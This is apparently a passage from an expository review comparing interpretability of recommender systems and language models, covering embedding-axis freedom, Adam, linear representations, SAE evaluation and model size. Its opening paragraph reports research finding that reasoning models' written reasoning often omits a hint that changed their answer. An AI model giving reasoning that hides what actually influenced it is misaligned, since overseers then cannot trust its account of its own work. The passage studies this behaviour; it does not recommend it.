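*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates for today's models may differ.

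The test is cleaner than its counterpart in recommenders because removing the hint leaves an ordinary question, whereas cutting a viewing history down to two films makes it unusual. But the test covers only influences that the researchers planted, so it can't show how often the reasoning leaves out influences that nobody thought to test.

The low fidelity is only superficially like that of explanations learned from customers' reviews, which never contained the recommender's reasons. A language model's reasoning comes before its answer and can shape it, so the stated steps may well have affected the answer even if they leave out the hint. In both cases, training mostly rewards something other than fidelity. The review-based explanations are rewarded for resembling a review, and the language model is usually rewarded for a correct or well-liked answer.

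Readers are unlikely to notice that the reasoning leaves out the professor's remark. It can be as convincing as the film synopses that Balog and Radlinski's participants found fairly transparent. Only the second run, without the hint, shows that anything is missing.

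## How far recommenders and language models are alike

Many of the failures that researchers found in language models had a counterpart in recommenders. That could be a coincidence, because a lesson from one kind of model applies to the other only if the two are alike in the respects that matter. The argument that they are has three premises:

1. Both learn vectors and turn them into scores with dot products, so their axes are equally arbitrary.
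2. Both represent concepts as directions that add up.
3. A check that exposes a wrong label in one will expose it in the other.

Each premise is partly true, and each faces a serious objection.

### Dot products and free axes

Language researchers had to deal with arbitrary axes before large language models existed. Older systems learned one fixed vector for each word from the contexts in which it occurs. Latent semantic analysis, for example, factorizes a table of contexts and words, much as a recommender factorizes a table of users and items. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that two later methods, word2vec and GloVe, also use the word and context vectors only through their product. Multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix therefore doesn't change how well they fit the text, as long as the context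 vectors are adjusted to keep the product the same.

Researchers usually judged these vectors by their cosines, for example by checking whether words that people consider similar have similar vectors. Rotations and uniform rescaling don't change the cosines, but other transformations do. For vectors of d numbers, there are d(d + 1)/2 − 1 independent ways to change the cosines without changing the fit, or 45,149 for vectors of 300 numbers. Some researchers had been tuning their vectors in one of these ways, by raising the factor strengths from the SVD to an adjustable power and keeping whichever power did best on word tests. Carrington and colleagues found that replacing the real strengths with arbitrary numbers sometimes did better. One method can therefore beat another partly because of an arbitrary choice among solutions that fit equally well.

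The last step of a large language model has the same freedom. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the output probabilities stay the same if a matched pair of matrices transforms the text's final vector and the token vectors. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every token's score by the same amount. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) considers only these final vectors, because existing theorems on when two models' vectors must be equivalent don't cover earlier layers.

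Language models also resemble recommenders in their outputs. A language model's scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each text so far and a column for each possible continuation. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) reports that such tables are approximately low-rank, which means that a short vector for each row and each column is enough to reproduce them fairly well, as with a recommender's table of users and items.

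### Preferred axes in CLIP

Varimax recovers axes when the data points form streaks instead of a round cloud, and this idea also works on a neural network. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors and learns to give matching pairs high scores, so it resembles a two-tower recommender. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether its image vectors have preferred axes:

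1. They used the SVD to give the cloud of vectors equal variance in every direction, so that a merely stretched cloud would not count.
2. They measured how far the cloud departs from a bell curve, once by its kurtosis and once by the best varimax score that any rotation achieves.
3. They repeated the measurements on copies of the data in which they had rotated each image's vector at random, independently of the others. This removes any preferred direction.

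Both measures differed clearly between the ImageNet photographs and the rotated copies. They did not differ clearly for images of pure noise (p = 0.62 and 0.81), so the test doesn't find structure in all data.

The result shows that some directions are special, but not that they match concepts, since two round clusters of points would also give a positive result. CLIP's scores still don't depend on the choice of axes, so the shape of the data makes some directions special, as in factor analysis.

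### What can fix the axes

The main objection to the first premise is that functions such as ReLU act on each coordinate separately, which rules out most rotations. How freely the axes can be rotated therefore depends on the part of the transformer.

| Place in the transformer | Changes that can leave the output the same |
|---|---|
| Vector passed from layer to layer | Rotations and reflections |
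| Queries and keys in an attention head | Any invertible matrix |
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering and positive rescaling |
| Final vector and token vectors, taken alone | Any invertible matrix |

The first row applies to models with RMSNorm, a step that divides a vector by the typical size of its entries. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating a vector before or after this step gives the same result, so the vectors in all layers can be rotated together and the weights adjusted to keep the model's output the same. The second row applies to queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares by dot product to decide which earlier words matter. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that cosines between keys therefore have no fixed meaning. Common ways of encoding word order reduce the freedom to transform these vectors but don't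 remove it. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to decide which tokens to drop, so two models that compute the same function could drop different ones.

Training can also favour certain axes even where the finished model doesn't require them. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that preferred axes emerge in practice in the vectors passed between layers, and cites work that attributes this to Adam, a common training method. Adam scales the step for each coordinate according to the size of that coordinate's recent gradients, so rotating the starting point changes how it behaves.

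Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, demonstrated this with pairs of small transformers learning arithmetic. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start, but one had rotated queries and keys. Under ordinary gradient descent, they differed no more than rounding error would explain. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

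Adam's dependence on the axes doesn't separate language models from recommenders, because Arviv and colleagues trained their recommenders with Adam too. Singh also found the effect in matrix factorization. When the known measurements allowed many solutions, Adam recovered a hidden matrix with an error of 0.57, compared with 0.20 for a version that uses one step size for all coordinates. About 30% of the gap came from Adam's dependence on the axes. Even predictions for empty cells can therefore depend on arbitrary axes if no penalty selects one solution. Adam favours whichever coordinates it is given, so this preference doesn't give an axis a meaning.

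### Concepts as directions

The second premise has a simple mathematical form. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) writes it as

h = A c

where h is the activation, c lists the amount of each concept, and each column of A is one concept's direction. For a shopper's averaged purchases, this follows from treating the shopper as a mixture of types. For a language model it is a hypothesis, known as the linear representation hypothesis.

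Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is several hypotheses. Steering vectors and probes, for example, change differently when the axes of the activation space change. Suppose that a steering vector and a probe are both (1, 1). If we stretch the first coordinate of every activation by 3, the equivalent steering vector is (3, 1) and the equivalent probe is (0.33, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6, although the model's behaviour is unchanged. Item and user vectors in matrix factorization are related in the same way. In both cases, it is safe to compare the two kinds of vector by cosine only if the axes can be rotated but not otherwise changed.

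Some concepts also need more than one direction. Yao and colleagues cite work showing that language models can arrange the days of the week in a circle. The step from Monday to Tuesday then points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector shifts every day to the next. The circle still lies in a two-dimensional subspace, but a list of separate features would not show it. A recommender might represent seasons in the same way.

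A more basic objection is that a dictionary of directions describes a state, but a language model computes in a series of steps. In matrix factorization, the dot product is the whole calculation, so an accurate account of the vectors leaves little out. In a language model, a dictionary for one layer doesn't explain what the next layer does with those features. Researchers often apply a direction from one layer unchanged at another because the vectors have the same number of dimensions, but Yao and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the directions equivalent.

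The same objection applies less strongly to transformer recommenders. Klenitskiy and colleagues got similar results from each of their model's three layers, which would be surprising in a language model with dozens of layers. Averaging a viewing history also discards its order. Someone who moved from horror to romance gets the same average of film vectors as someone who moved the other way, and *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* acknowledges that its search can't find "viewers who shifted from A to B".

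### Checking against a list

The third premise is weakest for checks that need labels known to be correct. Films come with genres and tags, which Klenitskiy and colleagues used to score their features. They also noted that the lack of good measures of interpretability is a main open problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Text has some equivalent labels, such as its language or the tags on a forum post, but nobody has labels for when a model intends to deceive its reader.

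The recommenders' lists of labels are incomplete. Klenitskiy and colleagues kept only the 20 most popular of the 853 genre labels in the music data they used. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* started with 1,051 product categories and removed those with fewer than 40 products, which left 500. A feature for a rare concept would have had no label to match. Arviv and colleagues attribute the low purity of one crime feature to films that fit the theme but lack the label, so a low score can result from missing labels.

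The choice of test labels can also change which method looks best. On MovieLens, where film titles defined the right answers, comparing a request with the titles a user had watched was about as good as an SAE at ranking users overall. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* repeated the test with 14 demographic labels that no part of the method had seen. The title comparison fell almost to chance, significantly below the SAE.

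This objection doesn't apply to retraining with another seed, substituting random directions or deleting a supposed cause, because these checks work on concepts that nobody has labelled.

### Size

The models also differ greatly in size, although some studies gave their SAEs as many features per number as a language model's.

| Study | Numbers per vector | SAE features | Features per number |
|---|---|---|---|
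| Arviv and colleagues, music | 100 | 70 | 0.7 |
| Arviv and colleagues, films | 20 | 22 | 1.1 |
| *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, films | 256 | 1,024 | 4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64 | 1,024 | 16 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | 64 | 2,048 | 32 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 73,728 | 32 |

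The tests are more prone to chance matches in direction in the small models, even though the ratio of directions to numbers per vector is the same. With 64 numbers per vector, the closest of 2,048 random directions has a cosine of about 0.4 with any given direction. With 2,304 numbers per vector, the closest of 73,728 has a cosine of only about 0.09.

A small catalogue makes a recommender's item features easier to check. MovieLens 1M has 3,706 films, so a researcher can check a feature against every one, whereas nobody can list every text a language model might receive.

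### A person or a word

A user vector summarizes a whole history, while a language model's activation belongs to one token in its context. In the MovieLens SAE of *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, about 80 of the 1,024 features (8%) were active for the average user. In the Gemma SAE in the table, 160 of 73,728 (0.2%) were active. Part of the gap comes from the researchers' settings, but a person who has rated a hundred films probably also has more tastes than one word has meanings. SAEs rely on few concepts being present at once, so user vectors may be harder for them to separate into features, despite being small.

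### Selling and auditing

Recommender researchers often want control over what people see. Spišák and colleagues imagine an editor turning up a "David Lynch" feature for people who have shown no interest in his films. Research on language models has focused more on finding faults. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists safety, ethics, accountability and scientific understanding as the reasons to explain them.

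Promoting films and auditing a model for gender bias need different evidence. A "horror" feature is good enough for promotion if it moves enough horror films up the rankings, even if the model also represents horror elsewhere. An auditor who wants to show that a model ignores gender has to account for every way gender could affect the output. A feature that captures only half of the effect could be worse than none if it gives the auditor false confidence.

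People interpret recommenders and language models for some of the same reasons. An auditor of a job recommender, for example, has the same problem as an auditor of a language model that screens CVs. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* proposes using its method for auditing, but warns that searchable user vectors also make it easier to infer sensitive facts, such as a recent life event.

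### Test case or separate problem

Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these similarities. *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* calls user embeddings "a natural new test case" for methods developed on language models. They are appealing as a test because researchers can know the right answers in advance, as with the artificial shoppers. But a method's success on data that fit its assumptions doesn't show that language models fit them too.

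Like a recommender that combines user and item vectors, a language model combines two sets of vectors in its last step. Arviv and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they say recommenders "differ fundamentally" from language models because recommenders combine separate user and item vectors instead of passing one vector through a shared space. Klenitskiy and colleagues describe predicting the next item as "very similar to the language modeling task" and needed few changes to the method.

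Wang and colleagues urge caution in comparing recommenders with language models because many recommenders aren't transformers, and they learn from item numbers that carry no meaning of their own. Arviv and colleagues trained nested SAEs, in which the first features have to reconstruct the vector without help from later ones. The early features in a language model tend to be general categories of meaning, but on music data they were large audiences, such as mainstream metal listeners, and later ones were niches such as Nordic melodic death metal. A broad feature in a recommender can therefore represent a popular taste as well as a general concept.

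So far, researchers have taken SAEs from language models to recommenders. Klenitskiy and colleagues trace SAEs to techniques for studying signals in the brain's visual cortex, which researchers then adapted to language models. Wang and colleagues applied them to recommenders in 2024, and the other recommender studies in the table followed in 2025 and 2026. None of these studies describes an SAE method that moved from recommenders to language models. When SAEs split one concept into several features in both kinds of model, the shared method may be the cause, so the similarity is weak evidence that the models themselves are alike.
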